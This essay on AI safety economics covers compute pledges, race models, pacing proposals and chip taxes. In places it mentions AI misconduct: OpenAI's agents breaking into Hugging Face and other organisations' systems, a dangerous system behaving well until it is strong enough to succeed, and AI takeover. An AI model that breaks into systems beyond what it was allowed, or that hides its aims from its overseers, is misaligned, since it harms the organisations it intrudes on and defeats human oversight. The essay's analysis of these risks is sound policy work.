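Resources that a company promises to safety may never reach it. In July 2023 OpenAI created a "superalignment" team to work on controlling systems much smarter than people. It promised to devote 20 per cent of the compute it had secured by then to this problem over four years. The team's leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, both left in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team. Leike wrote that the team had sometimes struggled to get compute and that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Fortune reported the same month, citing about half a dozen people, that the team never received close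 to 20 per cent and that the company repeatedly turned down its requests for compute.

The promise was also smaller than it sounded, because it covered only the compute OpenAI had secured by mid-2023. If the company's compute then doubled every year, a fifth of the 2023 amount would be little more than 1 per cent of the total four years later. Newer commitments are mostly fixed amounts for outside groups, such as NVIDIA's 250 million dollars' worth of compute. These are easier to check, but they also become smaller relative to the industry as it grows, and they don't show what the laboratories themselves prioritise.

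An earlier grant helped to build a leading laboratory. In March 2017 Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving, awarded OpenAI, then a nonprofit, 30 million dollars over three years. The foundation's main aim was to influence OpenAI's approach to safety. As part of the arrangement, Holden Karnofsky, who ran the foundation, joined OpenAI's board. The foundation disclosed that two OpenAI researchers, Christiano and Dario Amodei, were its technical advisers, and that Karnofsky was engaged to Amodei's sister.

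Critics say that the grant gave OpenAI money and respectability when it needed both. The grant supplied nearly a quarter of the roughly 130 million dollars that OpenAI later said its nonprofit had received in donations. Defenders can answer that other rich donors had promised far more, that Microsoft invested a billion dollars in 2019, and that a board seat was worth having. The money probably helped OpenAI grow, but a company able to attract Microsoft seems unlikely to have failed without it.

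The influence was weak. Karnofsky left the board in 2021. The board dismissed OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023, but staff and investors forced it to take him back within days. By then, Amodei and several colleagues had left to found Anthropic, which takes safety seriously but is also one of OpenAI's strongest competitors. Funding a specific research project would at least have got the research done.

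### Safer systems and bolder developers

Even safety research that adds nothing to capability can encourage people to take more risk. The economist Sam Peltzman argued in 1975 that American drivers had cancelled out the benefits of safer cars by driving less carefully. Later studies have mostly found a much smaller effect on the roads. But AI developers often say they will release a more capable model once they have the right safeguards.

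Suppose researchers have done an amount $S$ of safety work, and a developer chooses how capable a system, $C$, to release. The chance of avoiding catastrophe is $e^{-C/S}$. The developer values a catastrophe at zero, life without the system at 1 and life with it at $1 + C$, so it maximises

$$(1+C)\,e^{-C/S}$$

The best choice is $C = S - 1$ if $S$ is above 1, and no release otherwise. The next table also shows what happens if a law or a technical limit caps $C$ at 3.

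| Safety work | Capability chosen, no limit | Chance of avoiding catastrophe | Capability chosen, limit of 3 | Chance of avoiding catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 100% | 0 | 100% |
| 2 | 1 | 61% | 1 | 61% |
| 4 | 3 | 47% | 3 | 47% |
| 12 | 11 | 40% | 3 | 78% |
| 30 | 29 | 38% | 3 | 90% |

If there is no limit on how capable a system the developer will release, more safety work always makes a catastrophe more likely, because the developer uses the extra safety to release a more capable system. Once the developer reaches such a limit, further safety work makes people safer. Similarly, hardly anybody died in aeroplanes before they were safe enough to carry passengers, but later improvements made flying much safer, because passengers gain little from a plane flown recklessly.

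The formula is deliberately simple, and nobody has measured how strongly AI developers respond to better safeguards. But the result suggests that safety research and limits on capability work better together than alone. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, Stafford, Trager and Dafoe model races between states and similarly find that when states are holding back from the riskiest technologies, making those technologies safer may achieve less than expected or even increase the danger.

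### Competition between developers

Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, study a race between several companies to build artificial general intelligence. Each company divides limited resources between speed, which improves its chance of winning, and safety, which lowers the chance that the winning system causes a catastrophe. If the same total resources are split among more companies, the companies spend more of them on speed, and the winning system is more likely to cause a catastrophe.

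Once enough companies are competing, they all keep racing even though each expects to lose by it. Suppose five equal companies compete for a prize worth 100, with a 30 per cent chance of a catastrophe in which each would lose 100. A company that stays in the race expects $0.7 \times 20 - 30 = -16$. If leaving would lower the chance of catastrophe only to 28 per cent, a company that left would expect −28. Every company would prefer that nobody raced, but any company that left on its own would be worse off.

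In this model of competition, giving every company more resources always brings the technology sooner. The extra resources can also make it safer when there are few competitors, because each company can invest more in both speed and safety, but they make a catastrophe more likely when there are many. Unrestricted support for AI companies is therefore a poor safety policy when many are competing, even if their leaders sincerely want to be careful. The model does not show that better safety methods make developers reckless.

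According to UChicago Harris (2026), the model also helps explain why some executives ask for regulation while investing billions in the race, since a rule that binds every company removes the pressure to cut corners. Gan's *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) tries to estimate the size of these competitive pressures.

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) offers some experimental support for the idea that competition drives risk-taking. Participants often chose unsafe development, even when their own maximum risk was 90 per cent, and those who were behind chose it more often than those who were ahead. People playing a game have much less to lose than a company facing a real disaster, but the pattern suggests that a safety method may do least good in companies that are trying to catch up.

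### The argument that safety makes failure worse

Some philosophers think that AI safety work may be harmful even without a race. Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne, in *AI Safety*, imagine a rock climber who is certain to fall. She is about four feet up and asks for chalk to improve her grip. The chalk will not prevent the fall, but it will let her fall from higher up, so it would be kinder to refuse. Applied to AI, the argument has four premises:

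1. A serious AI failure will happen. They define this as an event that directly kills at least 10,000 people.
2. The more powerful AI is when it first fails, the worse the result will probably be.
3. Safety work will probably delay the first failure until AI is more powerful.
4. People should not do something that they expect to make things worse.

It follows that people should not do safety work. Cappelen and colleagues present this partly as a puzzle and ask those who reject the conclusion to say which premise is wrong.

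An optimist would reject the first premise, arguing that safety can improve faster than the danger grows. Cappelen and colleagues answer that every safeguard depends on fallible people and devices, and that near-perfect safety is much harder to achieve than destruction. If AI helps with safety, its power to protect may on average match its power to harm, but one bad period could be enough for a disaster. Others would try to limit the damage from a failure instead of preventing it. Cappelen and colleagues think this faces the same difficulties, although they do not object to ordinary measures such as antiviral drugs.

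A third reply is that a first failure matters less than everything that follows it. This is the most damaging one. Suppose that safety work has a chance $q$ of preventing a final catastrophe. Without it, there is an early accident, which has a chance $s$ of stopping dangerous AI development for good. If the accident does not stop development, the catastrophe follows. When the catastrophe is much worse than the accident, safety work is the better choice if

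$$q > s$$

An AI accident need not end AI development the way a fall ends the climber's climb, because developers could start again the next week with almost the same technology. Cappelen and colleagues reply that if their reasoning is right for one climb, it is right for every later one, but that would follow only if each new attempt started from the ground. They also consider whether a later, more serious first failure would teach people more than a minor early one, but doubt that people could apply the lessons fast enough to keep up with AI.

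Cappelen and Hawthorne, with Simon Goldstein, make a related argument that is more relevant to $s$. Accidents can frighten the public into supporting a ban on dangerous AI research, so preventing accidents makes a ban less likely. The three suggest using accidents to build support for a ban.

Sterri and Skjelbred, in *Automation and Its Discontents*, agree that safety work might backfire in this way, but see serious problems with relying on accidents to bring about a ban. It may be wrong to let people come to serious harm for the sake of a ban that might never happen or might not be needed. Companies could describe a small accident as a fault they had fixed, and a very large one might come too late. There may also be no warning if a dangerous system behaves well until it is powerful enough to succeed. They would rather use the anger of workers who lose their jobs to AI to build support for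 a ban, though this has ethical problems of its own.

The events of 2026 give weak evidence that $s$ is low for minor accidents. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, the company brought in investigators and the British government found more money for safety, but development continued. An accident that killed thousands of people might have a very different effect. The argument is strongest for somebody who is almost sure that safety research will fail and that a disaster would lead to a lasting ban, but few people have good grounds for both beliefs.

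### Donors who own shares in AI companies

Many of the people who pay for outside scrutiny of AI companies gain financially when those companies do well. In 2021 Jaan Tallinn, the main donor behind the Survival and Flourishing Fund, led Anthropic's first large funding round. Dustin Moskovitz, whose fortune supports Coefficient Giving, and Eric Schmidt, whose fortune supports Schmidt Sciences, also invested. Much of the expected surge in philanthropy will come from shares in Anthropic and OpenAI.

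Donors with ties to AI companies can influence safety research without giving orders. If they prefer projects that fit their companies' plans, groups that test models will grow faster than groups that want to stop companies from building them. Researchers will notice which proposals get funded. There is a related problem in medicine, where a 2017 Cochrane review found that drug and device studies sponsored by manufacturers reached favourable conclusions about a third more often than other studies.

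The comparison is imperfect, because most safety donors neither choose a study's results nor sell the product it tests. Some believe that AI could kill everyone, which is a strong reason to want honest research. Employees of AI companies also disagree with one another, and some may fund groups that criticise their employer. A fair test would be whether, over the next few years, organisations that call for binding limits on AI receive less money than equally competent ones that do not.

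Another weakness, according to The Next Web, is that the budget for checking AI companies increasingly depends on how much those companies are worth. Redwood Research, which helped investigate OpenAI's agents, had received $36.6 million from Coefficient Giving in November 2025. That money came mostly from a Facebook fortune, but the next large grants may come from AI shares. If those shares fell because AI had disappointed investors, less scrutiny might be needed, but if they fell after a serious accident, the money would shrink when it was most useful.

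Alexander Berger of Coefficient Giving defends philanthropy's role by arguing that governments move slowly and companies should not regulate themselves. This is a good reason to accept philanthropic money while governments catch up. Donors can reduce their conflict of interest by selling their AI shares early and putting the proceeds into a fund whose managers have no stake in AI companies.

### Ways to reduce the problem

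Funders can choose work that companies have little commercial reason to do, such as studying how a model might deceive its overseers. This limits spillover into AI capability and makes the grant more likely to fund work that would not otherwise happen, because companies would probably fund profitable research themselves. But companies may ignore the results. RLHF spread quickly because it made products better, while companies may not adopt a safeguard that only adds costs unless the law requires it. Charities therefore have a reason to leave commercially valuable safety research to companies, even though that research is still worth doing.

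Independent evaluators can help identify mislabelled safety work, since they can choose tests that the developer has not seen and publish poor results. But they usually depend on the developer for access. An evaluator that could lose access after a critical report is not fully independent, even if a charity funds it entirely. Governments could legally require developers to grant access and could pay evaluators from a common fund. Every developer would contribute to the fund, but none would choose who tests its models.

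Public money avoids dependence on AI shareholders, but governments have their own conflicts of interest. Britain's AI package was meant both to protect the country and to help its AI companies grow. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that a cautious public AI project could help in some circumstances, by offering a safer route to the technology and encouraging private competitors to slow down. But such a project would itself be capability research, and it would help only if the government stayed cautious when rivals moved ahead.

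Auditing the share of compute that a company uses for safety would be the most direct way to deal with broken promises. The company should commit a fixed share of all the compute it uses each quarter, so that the amount for safety grows with the company. An outside auditor would check the computer logs and publish the result, and the safety team would control its own allocation. The auditor would also need a strict definition of safety, because otherwise a company could meet a 20 per cent target by counting the training that makes its chatbot polite. Even with an honest share, a safety team could do little with the compute if it had too few researchers.

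### Evidence of a net gain in safety

A safety project can speed up AI a little and still be worthwhile. Suppose it directly removes $a$ percentage points of risk but brings dangerous AI forward by $t$ years. If each extra year of preparation would have removed $g$ points, and developers respond to the project by taking $b$ points of additional risk, the project is a net gain when

$$a > g\,t + b$$

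If a year of preparation lowers the risk of catastrophe by 1 percentage point, bringing dangerous AI forward by four weeks raises the risk by about 0.08 points. RLHF would then have been worthwhile if it lowered the risk by more than that, ignoring any bolder behaviour it encouraged. If a year of preparation lowers the risk by 5 points, the increase is nearly 0.4. Nobody has measured these quantities for a catastrophe, but researchers can collect evidence on each of them.

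Researchers can measure the direct effect of a new safety method by testing the same model with and without it. A good result would be a large drop in dangerous behaviour with little or no gain in general ability. Across many models, those trained with the method should be safer than equally capable models trained without it, on tests the developers did not choose.

Spillover is harder to see, but funders can estimate whether product teams will adopt the method, how much it will add to sales, and how soon somebody else would develop it anyway. They should write down these estimates before making the grant, because the people who did the work will easily believe afterwards that any harm was inevitable.

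Evidence on whether better safety methods lead companies to take more risks has to come from the companies' decisions. If a developer gets a better monitoring system and immediately gives its agents more freedom, the new system has produced a net gain only if serious failures are less likely than they were under the old monitor, when the agents had less freedom.

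## What is given up when resources move from capability to safety

Moving people and compute out of capability research means giving up some benefits, even when the safety work succeeds. More capable AI could raise incomes and help cure diseases, and a developer or country that slows down may lose ground to a rival. The extra safety therefore has to be worth more than the benefits that people lose or wait longer for.

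### The risk worth taking for faster growth

Before estimating how much to spend on safety, Jones built a model in 2024 to ask how much risk a society should accept to have advanced AI at all. If nothing goes wrong, AI raises economic growth to 10 per cent a year, but there is a single chance, $\delta$, that it kills everyone. If people's remaining lives are worth $V_0$ without AI and $V_{AI}$ with it, developing AI is worthwhile when

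$$(1-\delta)\,V_{AI} > V_0, \quad\text{which means}\quad \delta < 1 - \frac{V_0}{V_{AI}}$$

How much existential risk from AI society should accept depends on how fast extra consumption loses its value as people get richer. The acceptable risk is 33 per cent if doubling a person's consumption halves the value of an extra dollar, but 2 per cent or less if it cuts that value to a quarter or an eighth. Jones explains that people who already live well gain less from a fourth television than from more years in which to enjoy what they have.

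A simplified example with invented numbers shows why the answer varies so much. Suppose that a year of life is now worth five times what a person consumes in it, and that consumption will triple without AI or rise thirtyfold with it.

| Value of an extra dollar when consumption doubles | Value of a year of life without AI | Value of a year of life with AI | Highest acceptable risk |
|---|---|---|---|
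| Halves | 6.10 | 8.40 | 27% |
| Falls to a quarter | 5.67 | 5.97 | 5% |
| Falls to an eighth | 5.44 | 5.50 | 1% |

In the last row, ordinary growth already provides nearly all the satisfaction that money can buy, so AI has little to add.

The acceptable risk is higher if AI would lengthen lives. Jones finds that even people with the most cautious preferences should accept a 25 per cent risk if AI would halve death rates, because dying of cancer is as bad for a person as dying because of AI. In the example, adding a third to everyone's remaining years would raise the acceptable risk in the last row from 1 to 26 per cent.

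But these figures are weak arguments against safety spending because they compare developing AI with never developing it. A society that moves resources to safety usually still gets the same benefits, but later and at lower risk.

### The cost of waiting

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), the philosopher Nick Bostrom considers delay from the point of view of people already alive. Gan's *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026) describes such work as comparing the safety gained by waiting with the danger of waiting.

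If AI would prevent many ordinary deaths, delaying it means that some people die before it can help them. About 0.75 per cent of the world's people die each year. If AI would prevent half of those deaths, a year's delay would mean that nearly 0.4 per cent of people die who would otherwise have lived longer. The delay would be worthwhile if it lowered the risk of extinction by more than about 0.4 percentage points. The threshold is probably lower, because most people who die in a given year are old and would lose fewer years than the average victim of extinction. Counting the income that people lose by waiting would raise it.

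The economists Philip Trammell and Leopold Aschenbrenner argue in *Existential Risk and Growth* (2026) that faster development can lower the total risk when standing still is also dangerous. As Gan explains, they distinguish the danger that builds up while a society stays at one level of technology from the danger of moving to the next. If the first is $r$ a year and the move takes $T$ years and carries a risk $s(T)$, the total is roughly

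$$rT + s(T)$$

Suppose the background risk $r$ is 0.1 per cent a year and the move itself carries a 5 per cent risk however long it takes. A society that moves in 20 years faces a total risk of about 7 per cent, and one that takes 50 years faces about 10 per cent. But if people use the time to make the move safer, its risk $s(T)$ falls as the number of years $T$ rises. Another year is then worth taking whenever it lowers $s$ by more than $r$. The case for speed is therefore strongest for someone who thinks safety researchers would learn little from extra time.

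Trammell and Aschenbrenner treat technology as a single quantity that can grow faster or slower. A society can also change the direction of technology by moving resources from capability to safety.

### A laboratory that divides its compute

Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, models that choice for a single AI laboratory under a regulator. The laboratory starts with 50 per cent of its compute in capability research, 5 per cent in safety research and 45 per cent serving customers. The model covers the 18 months in which AI goes from automating software engineering to outperforming top experts at almost everything. The chance of a catastrophe in any month, if none has happened yet, is

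$$\lambda = (h + k v)\,e^{-S}$$

Here $h$ is the danger of running systems at the current level of capability, $k$ is the danger of each step up in capability, $v$ is the speed of progress, and $S$ is the stock of safety knowledge. Adding about 0.69 to $S$ halves all later danger. If $H$ is the sum of $\lambda$ over the whole period, the chance of a catastrophe is $1-e^{-H}$.

Extra compute for safety has to come from customers or from capability research. Taking it from customers means they get less service, but it doesn't delay any new capabilities.

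Taking the compute from research slows progress. Speed in the model depends on the square root of research compute, so halving that compute cuts speed to about 71 per cent of its original level and stretches the 18 months to 22. Safety researchers then have longer to learn before each new capability arrives, but the laboratory also runs dangerous systems for longer at each level. In Gan's main comparison the first effect is larger, and taking compute from research removes 25 per cent more danger than taking the same amount from customers.

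Slower research costs customers twice, however. They get better models later, and they also wait longer for the compute that researchers will no longer need once the work is finished. The size of this second cost decides which source is cheaper:

| After the 18 months | Danger removed per unit of lost service, if customers give up compute | Danger removed per unit of lost service, if research gives up compute |
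|---|---|---|
| Customers can use all the freed compute | 0.084 | 0.062 |
| Customers can use none of it | 0.084 | 0.111 |

Taking compute for safety from customers gives up less than taking it from research if customers would end up with more than 63.5 per cent of all compute. Below that share, taking it from research gives up less. Either case is possible, because hardware built for training might serve customers badly.

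The answer also changes if research starts with more than 64 per cent of the compute, because taking a little from a large share hardly slows research. Gan concludes that in such a case the compute should come from research. Anthropic's accounts show that at least 73 per cent of its compute spending in the first half of 2026 went on something other than serving paying customers. But that figure includes free users and the company's internal use, so research's share could be below 64 per cent.

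### Where the fall from 75 to 51 per cent comes from

Gan lets the regulator take 11.5 per cent of the service that customers would otherwise receive during the 18 months, or about two months' worth. With customers giving up all the extra compute, the results are:

| Share of compute for safety | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|
| 5% throughout | 75% |
| 14.8% throughout | 58% |
| 25.8% for the first 30% of the rise in capability, then 5% | 52% |
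| More than a third at first, falling in steps to 5% by halfway | 51% |

Early safety work reduces risk more because it protects against all the danger that follows. Customers also lose less, since the early models are weaker and there is less compute to give up. If the chance of catastrophe starts at 25 per cent instead, the last plan lowers it to 14 per cent.

Both starting probabilities are assumptions. The 75 per cent comes from *How to pace the US frontier* (2026), by the AI Futures Project, a research group led by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo. The group offered it "for the sake of example" and guessed that careful regulation could lower the risk to 40 per cent. Gan treated the 40 per cent as the result of a 12-month pause at the start, and set the productivity of safety research to match.

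The model therefore assumes that a year of safety work achieves a great deal, and this assumption affects the result more than the starting probability does. The accumulated danger, $H$, falls by nearly half whether the chance of catastrophe starts at 75 or 25 per cent. Gan also tried a case in which safety research is less productive, carries over poorly to stronger models, and speeds up capability. In that case, keeping about 14.5 per cent of compute in safety lowers the chance of catastrophe only from 98.6 to 98.1 per cent.

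The main results also exclude any danger after 18 months. If the danger continues, the same safety share leaves a 99.3 per cent chance of catastrophe.

### When safety work also advances capability

In Gan's model, if safety compute also advances capability, better models arrive sooner and customers lose less service. A regulator who set the safety share at 14.5 per cent without knowing about this spillover would leave the chance of catastrophe at 58.7 per cent. A regulator who knew about it could move more compute to safety and reduce that chance to about 53 per cent.

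Being wrong about spillover therefore makes the result more than 5 percentage points worse. In the cases without spillover, not knowing how well safety research works makes it at most 0.15 points worse, because nearly the same division of compute is best in all of them.

Spillover helps here only because a regulator uses the time saved for more safety work, which a company in a race would be less likely to do.

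### Proposals to move compute

AI companies have made few commitments that would move compute from capability to safety. OpenAI's superalignment pledge largely failed, and Anthropic estimated that about 6 per cent of its research compute went to safety during one week of 2026. In September 2026, six AI and chip companies signed a White House accord that commits them to monitor their models, but Gan points out that it does not specify how much compute they must devote to safety.

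In July 2026, over 1,300 employees of AI companies asked the American government to help develop ways to "pace" automated AI research, that is, to deliberately limit its speed.

*AI 2040: Plan A*, from the AI Futures Project, describes the most ambitious version of this shift, in which the United States and China agree to delay superintelligence until 2040 while people continue to benefit from existing AI. "We're not exactly de-growthers," the project's Daniel Kokotajlo told Semafor. The reporter thought current systems could support years of innovation, but compared the required political cooperation to a fairy tale.

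In August 2026 the AI Futures Project proposed rules that the United States could adopt alone. One would make companies use at least 70 per cent of their compute to serve customers and 25 per cent for safety research, leaving at most 5 per cent for capability research. To stop companies from passing off capability work as safety, they would have to publish nearly all the code and results from the safety share. A company that used this compute to improve its products would fund the work alone, while its competitors would also benefit. However, companies might keep their best methods out of safety experiments, making the research less useful.

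The group would therefore start with a safety share of about 5 per cent and raise it once the rules worked. It also considered letting companies automate research only with models that finished training at least nine months earlier. In the long term, it would prefer to limit the risk itself, perhaps to an average of 1 per cent a month, but that would require assessors who could estimate the risk and resist company pressure.

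Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, gave a more detailed plan in November. Companies would log every job on their chips, classify it and publish the totals, and independent auditors would check them. Capability research would then face a cap. Larsen and Dean roughly estimate that a cap of 15 per cent from January 2027 would delay an "intelligence explosion", in which AI rapidly improves itself, by a year. They illustrate a somewhat looser limit:

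| Use of compute | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Capability research | 64% | 19% |
| Serving customers | 19% | 51% |
| Safety and other research that does not advance capability | 4% | 11% |
| Systems that check for misuse | 4% | 11% |
| Idle | 7% | 7% |

Most of the compute would go to customers, who would get more service from existing models but wait longer for better ones. The companies could also keep earning money. Larsen and Dean think a year's delay would probably not be enough to prevent an AI takeover, so governments would have to use the time to prepare stronger measures.

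The AI Futures Project and Gan disagree about when extra time is most useful. A fixed cap on research causes most of its delay while systems are still fairly weak, but the AI Futures Project would rather have the time later, when the danger is greater and AI can help with safety research. Gan favours early safety work, but assumes that safety research is equally productive throughout. In the model, later work becomes the better choice only if the productivity of safety research more than triples over the 18 months. Capable AI assistants might achieve that, so early spending is not clearly better.

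In *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D?*, written for the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, Fist, Khan and colleagues (2026) suggest first defining thresholds for the kinds of automated research that pose severe risks. The government would encourage a company to move compute and staff to safety, or to wider use of existing AI, only if the company crossed one of those thresholds. Capability might still improve much faster than it does today.

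This would give up much less if the danger never appeared, but it requires thresholds that give warning in time. Fist and colleagues recommend preparing now, for example by building a data centre whose activity outsiders can fully verify and giving CAISI at least $84 million a year. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, they are not certain that the benefits of pacing outweigh its downsides, especially if governments regulate badly.

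### A tax on AI chips

Jones ends by asking whether governments should tax AI chips and spend the money on safety research. If half of the 740 billion dollars that Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta plan to invest in 2026 were spent on AI chips, a 1 per cent tax would raise 3.7 billion dollars, about twice what the nine foundations expect to give. Raising 100 billion dollars would require a tax of about 27 per cent.

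A tax would give safety research a steadier income than donations that depend on share prices, but it is a blunt way to slow capability research because it would also make compute more expensive for hospitals and safety researchers. The government could refund the tax on those uses, but it would then need to verify what each company did with its chips. Gan also cites research showing that taxes work less well when developers disagree about the risk, because the most confident ones will pay and carry on.

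### The objection that China would gain

80,000 Hours' *China’s AI runs on American chips* reports that David Sacks, formerly President Trump's adviser on AI, argued against slowing down because the United States was "only six to nine months ahead of China" and so "every month counts". Advanced models increasingly resemble weapons, and Transformer's *DeepSeek’s boss made the case for export controls* argues that Chinese companies have much worse safety practices and often let anyone download their models. American restraint could therefore increase the risk if it let a less careful developer take the lead.

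Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, replies that America's real advantage is its compute, about nine times China's. 80,000 Hours puts the ratio at 16. China cannot quickly close the gap because its chip industry produces too few chips. DeepSeek's chief executive told investors that he needed 200,000 Huawei chips to train a leading model but could get only 16,000, and that he expected shortages for at least three years.

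Parrack estimates that a leading American laboratory has about 3.5 times as much compute as its Chinese counterpart, which might let it do research 1.9 times as fast. It could give up some of that speed to improve safety and security, but capping research at 15 per cent of its compute would eliminate the whole advantage. Its research compute would then equal 52.5 per cent of its rival's total compute. If the rival put 64 per cent of its compute into research, and speed again depended on the square root of compute, the American laboratory would work at about 91 per cent of its rival's speed. A six-month lead would shrink by about one month a year, which is tolerable for a short time.

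That calculation leaves out copying, which could support either side of the argument. Chinese companies train models on the outputs of American ones, so slower American progress would slow China too. The AI Futures Project estimates that if the United States stopped completely, China would need about a year to catch up. But a lead is worth little if China can steal the leading model. Parrack says that American laboratories are not on course to protect their models against a foreign government, and that pacing would give them time to improve their security.

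Pacing may also slow development less than it seems to. According to Parrack, failed training runs, forced pauses and a cancelled release have already set OpenAI back by weeks or months. Some of these delays followed incidents in which its agents broke into other organisations' systems. More careful development might have prevented some of these delays, though nobody knows how many.

If China came close to overtaking it, the United States could speed up again. That plan depends on knowing how far China has got, and American intelligence badly misjudged when the Soviet Union would have its first atomic bomb and, later, how many missiles it had.

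An agreement with China would reduce this problem, and the AI Futures Project thinks it could gain years or even decades, compared with about a year if the United States acted alone. But each government would need to check that the other was complying. Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, argues that almost any limit on AI research needs audited records of compute, because a developer could otherwise do the forbidden work on unmonitored chips.

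Present auditing methods are not good enough to verify a slowdown. Dean and Larsen (2026), in the full version of *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, say that their basic system could not do so reliably, but that further measures could limit the error to about 6 per cent. If that means 6 per cent of all compute, a company reporting 15 per cent for capability research could be using 21 per cent, and its research would go about 18 per cent faster than the rules intended. Governments could hide data centres, so an international agreement would also need monitoring equipment in the known ones and a way to find the hidden ones.

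The collapse of an agreement could also be dangerous. If countries kept adding chips while limiting research, they would have a huge amount of compute ready for a sudden race. In *Plan A*, the AI Futures Project proposes that each side be able to destroy the other's compute if the agreement fails.

Even limits within the United States face political resistance. Four in five Americans want safety rules even if they slow AI development, but Trump opposes limiting its pace, according to 80,000 Hours' *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*. Overriding a veto would take 67 votes in the Senate and 290 in the House.
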